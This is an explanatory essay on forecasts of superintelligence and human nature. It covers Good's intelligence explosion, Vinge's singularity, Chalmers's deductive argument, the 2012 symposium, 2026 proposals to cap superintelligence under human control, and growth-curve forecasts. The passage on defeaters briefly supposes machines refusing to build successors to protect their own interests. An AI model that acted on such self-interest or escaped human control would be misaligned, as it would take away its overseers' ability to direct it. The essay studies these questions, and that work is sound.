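# Can philosophy forecast how superintelligence would change human nature?

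## What would be forecast: superintelligence, the singularity and human nature

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Nobody has built one, but since the 1960s mathematicians, novelists and engineers have argued that somebody will, and many of them expect it to change human beings as well as machines. People might use such an intellect to raise their own abilities, or join their brains to it. It might also displace them, or alter what they care about. Other writers accept that superintelligence may come but deny that anyone can know in advance what people would be like afterwards.

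An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems designs a more intelligent one. The singularity is the point in history when greater-than-human intelligence replaces human intelligence as the driver of progress. An explosion would bring about a singularity, but a singularity could also occur without an explosion if machines only slightly more intelligent than people took over research and then improved slowly. Writers on the subject do not use these terms consistently, which causes some of the confusion about human nature.

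### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" goes back to *John von Neumann*, an obituary in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend, one of the founders of computing. They discussed the accelerating progress of technology and "changes in the mode of human life", which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The remark does not mention thinking machines. Just before it, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that people might cease to value abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". The earliest version of the idea was therefore at least as much about people as about technology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) quotes the remark in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity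 Is Near*, but replaces the words about the mode of human life with an ellipsis.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he expected such a machine to set off an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. This gap between people and machines would open even if people stayed exactly as they are.

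Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave "singularity" its present use in a short piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983, the earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was complaining partly as a novelist, because he thought nobody could still write a realistic story set more than a century ahead without putting a nuclear war in between to slow things down. In a 2001 interview he said that he and von Neumann both expected a future people could not know, but that his own reason was that technology would create something smarter than human beings.

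In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium a decade after the *Omni* piece, Vinge named four routes to that result. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. Links between people and computers might grow so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

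The routes to the singularity have different implications for people. If biological enhancement or a brain interface brings it about, it does so by changing human beings, so a forecast of the singularity by either route already includes a forecast of that change. If computers alone bring it about, any conclusion about people needs a further argument. Vinge thought the route through interfaces, which he called intelligence amplification, would probably prove much easier than pure AI, because humans already embody solutions to the hardest problems of development. But he used the term very broadly, and counted a person with a PhD and a good workstation as already on that route.

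Kurzweil defines the singularity as a coming period of technological change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, and as the culmination of a merger between biological thinking and technology. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he says this would happen around 2045 through nanotechnology that connects the brain to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and so multiplies its computing power millions of times. He stresses that the word is a metaphor and does not mean that anything becomes infinite. His definition makes it true by definition that the singularity will transform human beings, so the open question is whether a singularity will happen, whereas on Vinge's usage the claim that it will transform them needs separate evidence.

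### Three schools and their quarrel

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

The core claim of Kurzweil's school of accelerating change is that technological change feeds on itself, so people are wrong when they intuitively expect about as much change in the years ahead as they have seen in their own past. The school's strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

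Yudkowsky attributes the event-horizon school to Vinge. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, making the future different in kind from anything better gadgets could bring. Its strong claim, the event-horizon thesis, is that nobody can predict what happens after minds smarter than human exist. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it will move, you must play chess as well as it does. Vinge made a similarly absolute claim in a 1995 *Wired* interview, catalogued by Elon University, when he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". His 1993 paper is less strict and offers guesses about how minds might merge.

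The core claim of the intelligence-explosion school, which Yudkowsky traces to Good and to which he assigns himself, is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence will speed up its own improvement. The strong claim adds that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical. At an average of 1.1, one improvement leads to nearly seven in the twentieth round, while at 0.9 the process has almost died out by then. Above an average of one, Yudkowsky expects a rapid ascent to superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

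The core claims support one another, but the strong claims do not. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who describes 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the event-horizon thesis is right, the forecaster is trying to predict what a smarter mind will do, which nobody can. If the strong explosion claim is right, the curve is far too slow, because progress will by then run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. These two claims also clash with each other, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out. The claim that intelligence will climb quickly to its physical limits is itself a prediction about the time after smarter minds exist, which the event-horizon thesis rules out.

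All these clashes concern what comes after that point. A forecaster who only uses a curve to date the arrival of AI does not contradict the event-horizon view. But a writer who follows Kurzweil on the shape of the later twenty-first century, Good on its speed and Vinge on its strangeness is making three claims that cannot all be true. Yudkowsky's six claims mention human beings, if at all, only as possible carriers of greater intelligence. They do not cover what people would want, whom they would love or what they would think right.

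### How much intelligence, and how much exists now

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" exceeds the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. For his argument, he measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the machines need not be conscious, and he does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. Vinge similarly distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a mind like ours that runs faster, from the "strong" kind, and he doubted that a thousand years of high-speed thinking would give a dog's mind any human insight. Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion, and Chalmers (2012), in *The singularity*, kept that usage when replying to 26 commentaries.

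In December 2026 AI systems surpass the best human specialists at some tasks and trail ordinary professionals at others. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, that some 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In November three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, settled a decades-old question about networks. They wrote that an AI model had generated the main ideas and that they had checked and simplified them, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). But on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects, Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat a human professional on 41.3% of projects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2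 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The best agent had managed 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). In parts of mathematics it is already fair to ask whether people or AI systems are driving progress, but superintelligence has not arrived, because it would have to extend to nearly every field.

### Three meanings of human nature

Whether it makes sense to forecast that human nature will change depends on what "human nature" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* surveys the term's intertwined uses, which go back to Plato, Aristotle and Aristotle's medieval readers. Three matter here: the traits typical of human beings, a fixed essence, and a moral standard.

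In the plainest sense, human nature is the set of traits and capacities typical of human beings, such as walking on two legs, speaking, planning ahead, or preferring a reward now to a reward later. "Typical" is a statistical notion, so some people can lack a typical trait, and the list can change over time. For example, the philosopher Edouard Machery thinks dark skin stopped being part of human nature about 7,000 years ago, if that is when human skin colour became varied. In this sense, human nature changes when a common trait becomes rare or a rare one becomes common. Researchers can in principle count how many people have a trait, so a forecast of such a change is an ordinary empirical claim.

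The details of a definition still determine what counts as a change to human nature. Machery includes only traits that evolution explains and excludes those that come from social learning. A memory implant would therefore add nothing to human nature, even if everyone had one, while a drug that abolished an evolved emotion would take something away. Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz have a broader account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they count the whole system of genes and surroundings in which people develop among the causes that make up human nature. A human newborn's brain is less than 30% of adult size and keeps growing at the fetal rate for a year, while the child already sees and hears, so the child's surroundings can do much to shape it. On this account, a new way of bringing up children could alter human nature without changing any genes.

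A stricter notion is that of an essence, a set of inner properties that every member of a kind has, that nothing else has, and that make the thing what it is. Gold's essence is the 79 protons in its nucleus. If human beings had an essence too, human nature could not change. Gold that loses a proton becomes platinum, which is a different element and not an altered form of gold. Likewise, people who lost the human essence would become something else, so a forecaster who predicted that loss would be predicting the end of humanity, or its replacement.

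David Hull, a philosopher of biology, objected that an evolving species has no such essence. Species evolve because their members vary. Some people lack legs, an internal organ, or the capacity for language, and they are still human. Even if every living person shared some trait, mutation and the reshuffling of genes could end that in a later generation. On Hull's view, an organism is human because of its place in a network of mating and descent. Stotz and Griffiths report in *A Developmental Systems Account of Human Nature* that almost all authors now accept that no fixed inner essence defines the species.

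Hull's view has odd consequences for forecasts of the end of humanity. Engineers could completely remake people's descendants, and they would still be *Homo sapiens* as long as they stayed in the same network of reproduction and the species did not split. A computer copy of a living person's mind would be outside the species from the start, however faithful the copy. Hull allowed that an artificial organism might belong if it had offspring with ordinary humans.

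Kurzweil brings back the idea of a human essence. He writes that we will remain human after the merger because ours is the species that "inherently seeks to extend its physical and mental reach" beyond its current limits. By this definition, merging with machines could never count as a loss of humanity, whatever it did to people. I doubt this would do much to persuade a critic who fears such a loss, since the definition leaves out everything the critic wants to keep.

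Finally, some philosophers use "human nature" to mean a moral standard, the fully developed human form that people ought to reach. If that form includes reason, people ought to be rational, or others ought to enable them to be. A forecaster can predict that people will fall short of the standard or stop believing in it, and either would be a change in typical traits. But observing the future would not show whether the standard is correct, or whether it would still apply to people who had remade themselves, because those are moral questions.

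This is why transhumanists and bioconservatives could agree on every forecast and still oppose each other. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits. Bioconservatism is the view that people should refuse some such changes because they would damage something valuable in human nature. The two sides disagree about enhancement, a technical change that raises a person's capacities above the present human range. Enough enhancement would produce a posthuman, a being with at least one general capacity far beyond the present human maximum. The most drastic proposal is uploading, which moves a mind from a brain to a computer by copying or replacing the brain's working parts. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) expects that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological core entirely,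 either by gradually replacing the brain or by having it scanned.

### Kinds of forecast

Forecasters also make different kinds of claims, and each kind would be shown wrong in a different way. The example throughout is a merger of people with machines.

| Kind | Example | Succeeds if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | People will merge with machines. | They do, at any date. | It becomes impossible, for instance because people die out first. |
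| Timing | Most people will have merged with machines by 2045. | Most have by then. | Most have not. |
| Direction | People will rely less and less on their own memories. | The trait moves that way from a known starting point. | It stays put or moves the other way. |
| Possibility | People may merge with machines, live beside them unchanged, or die out. | The actual outcome is on the list. | Something else happens. |
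| Conditional | If machines far outthink people, people will merge with them. | Machines do, and people merge. | Machines do, and people don't. |

A forecast that something will happen is hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply "not yet". Vinge saw this difficulty and described what the world would look like if the singularity were not coming. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design of increasingly complex machines. Some computers would be very powerful, but none would ever "wake up".

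A forecast is easier to prove wrong if it gives a date. Ulam remembered most of von Neumann's forecasts about the Second World War as "amazingly correct", but his expectation of another calamity almost immediately afterwards as wrong. Ulam could judge these forecasts only because everyone can tell whether a war has started. It is much less clear what would show that Kurzweil's period of deep and irreversible transformation had begun, though his later prediction of brains connected to the cloud is easier to check. Forecasts are also harder to check when they are given as probabilities. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, so neither outcome would prove him wrong. Readers can judge whether a forecaster's probabilities deserve trust only from a record of many such estimates.

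A forecast of the direction of change can be right even when its date is badly wrong, and for questions about human nature it may be more useful than a forecast of timing. It needs a measurable trait and a record of that trait's earlier level. Forecasts of what is possible require less, so they are easier to make. Vinge's possibilities in 1993 ranged from human extinction, through human-like minds working as components of larger ones, to people who become their own successors. A long enough list of possibilities cannot turn out wrong, so it is useful only to the extent that it rules outcomes out.

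Philosophical arguments about superintelligence mostly end in conditional forecasts. Nobody can test a conditional forecast until its condition comes true, and a forecaster can make it trivial by adding exceptions. Chalmers argues that there will be superintelligence within centuries, absent "defeaters". He points out that this conclusion would be close to trivial if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity. So he restricts the term to whatever stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. His forecast is then no longer trivial, but it is only about machines. Anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about people has to argue separately that superintelligence would lead to some particular change in them.

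## The deductive argument for an intelligence explosion

Good needed only a few sentences to argue that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion. Chalmers turned that reasoning into a deductive argument, one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. Anyone who rejects the conclusion then has to say which premise is false. With AI, AI+ and AI++ standing for machines at human level, above it and far above it, the argument runs:

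1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI within centuries.
2. Absent defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ within decades.
3. Absent defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ within a few more decades.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist within centuries.

Chalmers picked such long periods so that the argument would not depend on anyone's estimate of a date.

### Reaching human level and passing it

Chalmers expects human-level AI mainly because he thinks people will eventually be able to emulate the brain. Like every other organ, the brain appears to be a machine, a system of parts that interact according to laws. Emulating it means simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce roughly how the person behaves. Since Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, a successful emulation would be AI.

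The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computation can reproduce human thought. Chalmers answers that the machine need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain uses unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could build a device that uses them too. Chalmers takes more seriously the possibility that something nonphysical helps to steer the brain and that nobody could reproduce its effects, though he sees little evidence for this and considers the question open. In reply to critics who think the brain is too complex to simulate, he later offered a rough timetable, which he admitted was not scientific. He allowed until the end of this century to simulate individual cells and their connections, another century for whatever structure remains, and a third century for the body and its surroundings.

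Chalmers also argued from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce intelligence much faster. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a weakness in this argument. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, any creatures who ask how it evolved will find that it did so on their own planet, so its appearance on Earth is poor evidence that the process is easy. Shulman and Bostrom thought other evidence, such as the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses, could partly repair the argument. Chalmers agreed, but gave the argument from evolution a secondary role from then on.

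Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If such a method produced the AI, then by definition somebody can soon improve it and produce something smarter. Whether AI will come from such a method is an open question. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot easily improve the process to have more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same limitation, because a more accurate copy of a brain is still only about as intelligent as the original.

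So Chalmers's best argument for human-level AI relies on brain emulation, a method that does not lead beyond that level. He suggests that emulated brains would help researchers find another method, since the emulations could run faster, work in large groups and be modified for experiments. Machine learning avoids this difficulty because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. The leading systems of 2026 came from machine learning, and successive versions have improved quickly on the Remote Labor Index. Their record supports both the step to human-level AI and the step beyond it more directly than any comparison with brains or evolution.

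Chalmers's argument also allows AI+ to come about through a change in human beings. He measures AI+ against present human intelligence and stipulates that a person who thinks partly with nonbiological components, such as a brain implant, counts as artificial. A sufficiently intelligent person with an implant would therefore be AI+. Nothing in the argument makes this more likely than a change in machines alone. Chalmers suspects that brains with a biological core would take part only in the first stage of an explosion, because biology limits their speed and perhaps the kinds of thinking they can do.

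### Good's recursion and the proportionality thesis

The step from AI+ to AI++ comes from Good. Suppose that the most intelligent machine people can build is 10% more intelligent than they are, and that a designer 10% more intelligent than a human can build machines 10% more intelligent than the best a human can build. Then the machine can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the successor can do the same, and so on. By mathematical induction, a more intelligent generation follows each one unless a defeater intervenes.

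The crucial assumption, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. It only has to hold for some class of machines, one size of step, and enough generations to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, gains of 10% per generation would reach it in 49 generations.

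The thesis might also fail. Chalmers describes a case of diminishing returns in which a 10% gain leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains continue forever but total no more than about 21%. The table compares his two cases with two others. In one, each gain is a tenth larger than the last. In the other, each gain is 10% divided by the generation number.

| Gains in successive generations | Intelligence after 10 generations (human = 1) | Generations to reach 100 |
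|---|---|---|
| 10%, 11%, 12.1%, … | 4.4 | 20 |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 2.6 | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 1.33 | about 60 billion billion |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 1.21 | never |

The first gain is 10% in all four rows, so engineers who built a machine slightly better than themselves at designing machines could not tell from that success which row they were in. The bottom two rows also have the same second gain, although intelligence has no ceiling in one and stops a little above the human level in the other. In practice, neither would produce an explosion.

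The favourable case unfolds faster if the machines also gain speed. Chalmers imagines that each machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. The generations would then take two calendar years, one year, six months and so on, and an infinite number would fit into four years. Physical limits would interrupt the process, because the forty-ninth generation would have to finish its work in less than a millionth of a second. Speed would not raise the 21% ceiling in the bottom row, but Chalmers notes that slightly more intelligent machines working enormously faster could still have some of the effects of an explosion.

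He defends proportionality by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their ability is fairly small, he says, but Turing's designs led to the computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. The example shows that a small difference between designers can make a large difference to what they produce. But the recursion requires machines that are better than their makers at designing machines, and Turing's computers were not better than Turing at designing computers. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad calls the growth assumptions behind such arguments undersupported.

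The argument also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. On a scale that counts each tenfold increase as one point, a hundredfold rise in intelligence is a rise of two points. Chalmers concedes that almost any measure on which the argument succeeds can be rescaled so that the argument fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit ordinary judgements well enough for "far more intelligent than a human" to keep its usual meaning.

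Chalmers retells a version of the argument about people, which he heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A superteacher is someone who teaches better than every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain probably imposes diminishing returns. The two arguments have the same form, so Good's conclusion depends on some difference between designing machines and educating people. A plausible difference is that engineers can replace a machine's hardware, whereas a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has.

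### Science, happiness and other capacities

Some psychologists doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, even among humans. Chalmers therefore gives a version of the argument that doesn't use the word and refers instead to two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in a system's G brings at least a proportional increase in its ability to create systems with G. H is a capacity that people care about and that rises with G. For example, G might be programming ability and H might be skill at a particular kind of reasoning.

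In the formal version, G(x) is the amount of the capacity that system x has, and G′(x) is the most that x could give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying if two conditions hold. First, people can create a system with more G than they have. Second, among that system's descendants, whenever a has more G than b, G′(a)/G′(b) is at least G(a)/G(b). If the first machine exceeds its makers by a factor of δ, the machine after n generations can exceed them by a factor of at least δⁿ. With δ = 1.1, this again gives the 49 generations.

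H only has to follow G loosely. For any level of H, there must be some level of G, however high, that guarantees it. For example, if a hundredfold rise in H took a thousandfold rise in G, gains of 10% per generation in G would produce it in 73 generations, instead of the 49 needed if H rose in proportion to G. Without this link, G could explode while H stayed the same.

Chalmers lists several capacities whose explosion people might care about, including the capacities to do science, make weapons, bring about world peace and be happy. Most of these do not amplify themselves, so they would explode only if they increased along with something that does. He says this is perhaps more plausible for doing science than for being happy. Designing a better machine is largely a scientific task, so a better designer is likely to be a better scientist, but we have no similar reason to expect it to be happier.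 Chalmers similarly suggests that the ability to calculate might increase with intelligence while wisdom might not.

Present AI systems do far better at mathematics than at ordinary freelance work, which shows that capacities can develop very unevenly. This is compatible with Chalmers's argument, which requires only some type of system in which the right capacities rise together. But someone still has to show the connection for each capacity, because a general increase in "intelligence" does not guarantee it.

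He suggests that a designer need not be happy to be good at creating happy systems, so an explosion in design ability might lead to an explosion of happiness among the designer's creations, if the designer chose to make them happy. But these creations would be new beings. To conclude that existing people would become happier, a forecaster would need premises that the argument does not include: that the machines could change human happiness, that they or their owners would want to, and that people would let them.

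Other parts of human nature fit the scheme even less well. G and H are capacities that a system can have more or less of, and Chalmers measures them with positive numbers. People's loyalties, their attitudes to death and their views about what is worth doing are not amounts of a capacity. They could change greatly without an explosion in any capacity, and they could also stay the same during an explosion of science.

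### The 2012 symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted two special issues to the argument, an idea Awret and Chalmers settled on in 2010 (Awret 2012). In his reply to the 26 commentaries, Chalmers counted about four that wholeheartedly endorsed a singularity, eleven that leaned that way or treated it sympathetically, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that rejected it. The remaining one, by Richard Brown, was mainly about consciousness. By Chalmers's count, only one of the nine academic philosophers, Selmer Bringsjord, rejected the singularity outright. The eight AI researchers were more divided, with three wholeheartedly endorsing it and two rejecting it. The journal had invited many of the contributors, so these numbers are not a poll of either profession.

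The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion on that measure would still matter enormously. This reply defends the argument against Dennett's objection, but it makes the result depend on what the measure leaves out.

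Dennett and Chalmers met again in 2019 for a public debate. In the transcript, *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019), Dennett accepted that conscious AI is possible in principle, but he compared some imagined AI projects to a bridge across the Atlantic, which people could build but never will because it would cost too much and serve no sensible purpose. He wanted AI to remain a tool that advises people. Chalmers doubted that it would, because armies and financial firms gain speed by letting machines act directly. Dennett worried that long before superintelligence arrived, people would come to depend on ordinary AI and lose skills such as reading a map.

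The economist Robin Hanson accepted the conclusion but found it too weak to be interesting. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and culture and the economy have grown as well. Hanson argued that these trends will eventually produce superintelligence without Good's recursion. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the time limit. Three centuries of the Flynn effect would add 90 points, which might bring people to the level of AI+ but would not come close to a gap like the one between a human and a mouse. Hanson expected growth to speed up, but Chalmers said Hanson had given no argument for a speed-up on that scale. Analyzing premises cannot settle their disagreement, which is about how far to trust historical growth rates.

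The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) thought human life might well end before anyone created a singularity. He also drew on Bostrom's simulation argument. If superintelligent beings are likely to exist, and they run many simulated worlds, then most minds are simulated and ours probably are too. Our creators would then be likely to destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers replied that superintelligent scientists would probably run millions of simulations unobserved and collect the statistics at the end, as human scientists do, so the simulated beings would pose little danger to them. The argument already allows for ordinary catastrophes through the qualifier "absent defeaters", but this leaves open whether anyone will be alive when the conclusion comes true.

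Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, pointed out that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit, as in the bottom row of the table. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because each machine must exceed its maker by at least a fixed amount. McDermott also doubted that anyone could extend a single method without limit. Chalmers replied that he needed only a small extension, to get from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent machines would find new methods of their own. Both replies are correct about the structure of the argument, but they do not show that each machine will be able to build one that exceeds it by the fixed amount, which is essentially what McDermott doubted. As a fallback, Chalmers argued that even if intelligence were close to its limit, machines might do in one second what hundreds of Manhattan Project scientists did in years.

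Bringsjord tried to show that one of the premises must be false. Ordinary computers can calculate only what a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step computation, can calculate. Bringsjord held that human minds belong to a more powerful class, and that no machine in the lower class can create one in the higher. Chalmers found little reason to put humans in the higher class. If they do belong there, nature contains processes that engineers could also use, and even an ordinary computer might direct physical processes to assemble the more powerful machine. The lower class may also include everything from a mouse's intelligence to Einstein's, with plenty of room for greater intelligence. This seems decisive against the objection, because Bringsjord's classes do not correspond to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

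The most detailed exchange on Chalmers's argument left its central assumption, the proportionality thesis, almost untested. Chalmers thought that the success of his arguments might depend largely on this thesis, but he had no proof of it, and he complained that none of the commentators had focused on it. Awret credits the AI researcher Igor Aleksander with suggesting that design capacity may show diminishing returns, but Chalmers's reply to Aleksander deals with other points.

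### Defeaters and the proposals of 2026

Chalmers divides defeaters into situational and motivational ones. Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages of energy or money. Motivational defeaters, which he considers the most likely, are cases in which people or machines could create more intelligent systems but do not want to, or others prevent them. The machines themselves might decline to build successors, either because people designed them to or because they saw that successors would threaten their interests. A single machine that badly wanted to build a successor could restart the process, unless existing machines restrained it.

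Chalmers discussed deliberate prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who agreed that the US government would probably not try it because a foreign power might then get there first. By 2026 prevention had become a public proposal. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, the first of which would concern whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Their proposal faced the difficulty raised at West Point, with rival companies in place of rival states.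 OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September and, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards.

These limits would hold machines back while they lasted. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman also intend the limits to rise as safety techniques improve and as human capabilities grow, so if people enhanced themselves, developers would have a reason to raise the limits on machines.

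Diario TI reports that on the same day Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. A fixed wait would slow Good's recursion and prevent the speed explosion, in which each generation takes half as long as the last, but it would not prevent an intelligence explosion over a longer period. Even if all 49 generations in the constant 10% case had to wait, the delays would total about eight to twelve years, well within the centuries Chalmers allows.

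The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would go further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). It has not become law. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which is the step that Good's argument repeats.

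If such a ban held, it would not refute Chalmers, who concludes only that superintelligence will come within centuries if nothing of the kind prevents it. He doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely, but that is a political judgement that does not follow from his premises. He was also careful about what would come afterwards, writing, "We do not know what a post-singularity world will be like". He thought superintelligence might end disease or end the human race, and might make some intellectual work seem pointless to the people who now do it. His premises could all be true whether people enhance themselves, carry on much as before, or die out.

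## Growth curves and measured trends

Chalmers and Hanson ultimately disagreed about how far to trust historical growth rates. Forecasters who expect superintelligence within years rather than centuries rely mostly on such rates. They fit a curve to past progress and extend it. Whether the extension is useful depends on the type of curve and on whether the causes of past growth continue.

### One equation for several kinds of growth

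A single equation covers most of the curves in this debate:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+e)

Here x is the growing quantity, such as a population or a measure of machine ability, and dx/dt is the speed at which it grows. The constant a is positive, and the number e sets how strongly the speed depends on x. If e is zero, the speed is proportional to x. This is exponential growth, as in a savings account with a fixed interest rate, and x always takes the same time to double. If e is above zero, doubling x more than doubles its speed, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

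That is enough for x to reach infinity on a definite date. Between 2 and 4, x has twice as far to go as between 1 and 2, but it moves 2^(1+e) times as fast, so the second doubling takes 1/2^e as long as the first. With e = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, like the generations in Chalmers's speed explosion. If the first takes a year, the whole infinite series takes two years, and by then x has passed every finite number. The curve is a hyperbola, and mathematicians call the point where it becomes infinite a singularity. A small e only postpones the singularity, as the table shows for a first doubling of one year.

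| e | Third doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (straight line) | 4 years | 1,023 years | never |
| 0 (exponential) | 1 year | 10 years | never |
| 0.1 | 10 months | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 1 (hyperbola) | 3 months | just under 2 years | 2 years |

Real quantities run into limits. The simplest way to model a limit is to subtract a term from the growth rate that starts tiny and grows faster than the rest. For exponential growth this gives dx/dt = a·x − a·x²/K, the logistic equation, whose S-shaped curve levels off at K. When x is 1% of K, it still grows at 99% of the exponential rate, so an observer could hardly tell the two curves apart. Hyperbolic growth can level off in the same way. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that if the ceiling is high enough, a hyperbola might still describe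 the growth better than an exponential over an enormous range of x.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

Animals that compete for food in a closed space, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle, roughly follow a logistic curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suspected that people might do the reverse. People communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might be better at keeping itself alive. The three researchers, at the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula to them:

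N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula corresponds to an e of about 1.01 in the general equation, and it matched the estimates with a typical error of 7%. Its denominator reaches zero late in 2026, and the paper set the date of infinite population at Friday, 13 November. The paper predicted that "our great-great-grandchildren will not starve to death" because they would be squeezed to death. Time reported that von Foerster did not really believe this. The date has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive.

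For 1960, the denominator is 66.87 to the power 0.99, or 64.1, and the formula gives 2.8 billion people. For 2020, it is 6.87 to the same power, or 6.74, which gives 26.6 billion.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The formula held up well for more than 30 years and, if anything, erred on the low side. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms notes that population was still above the curve in 1994, about halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. Later data in *End of the world in 2026?* diverge from the curve around 2000. By 2020 the formula required population to grow by 14% a year, which would take a birth rate that no country has ever approached.

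Von Foerster and colleagues gave their date a margin of error of five and a half years either way. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But these margins measure only how precisely the past data locate the curve's end if the curve has the right shape, and the shape turned out to be wrong. The formula is also wrong about the distant past, because it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

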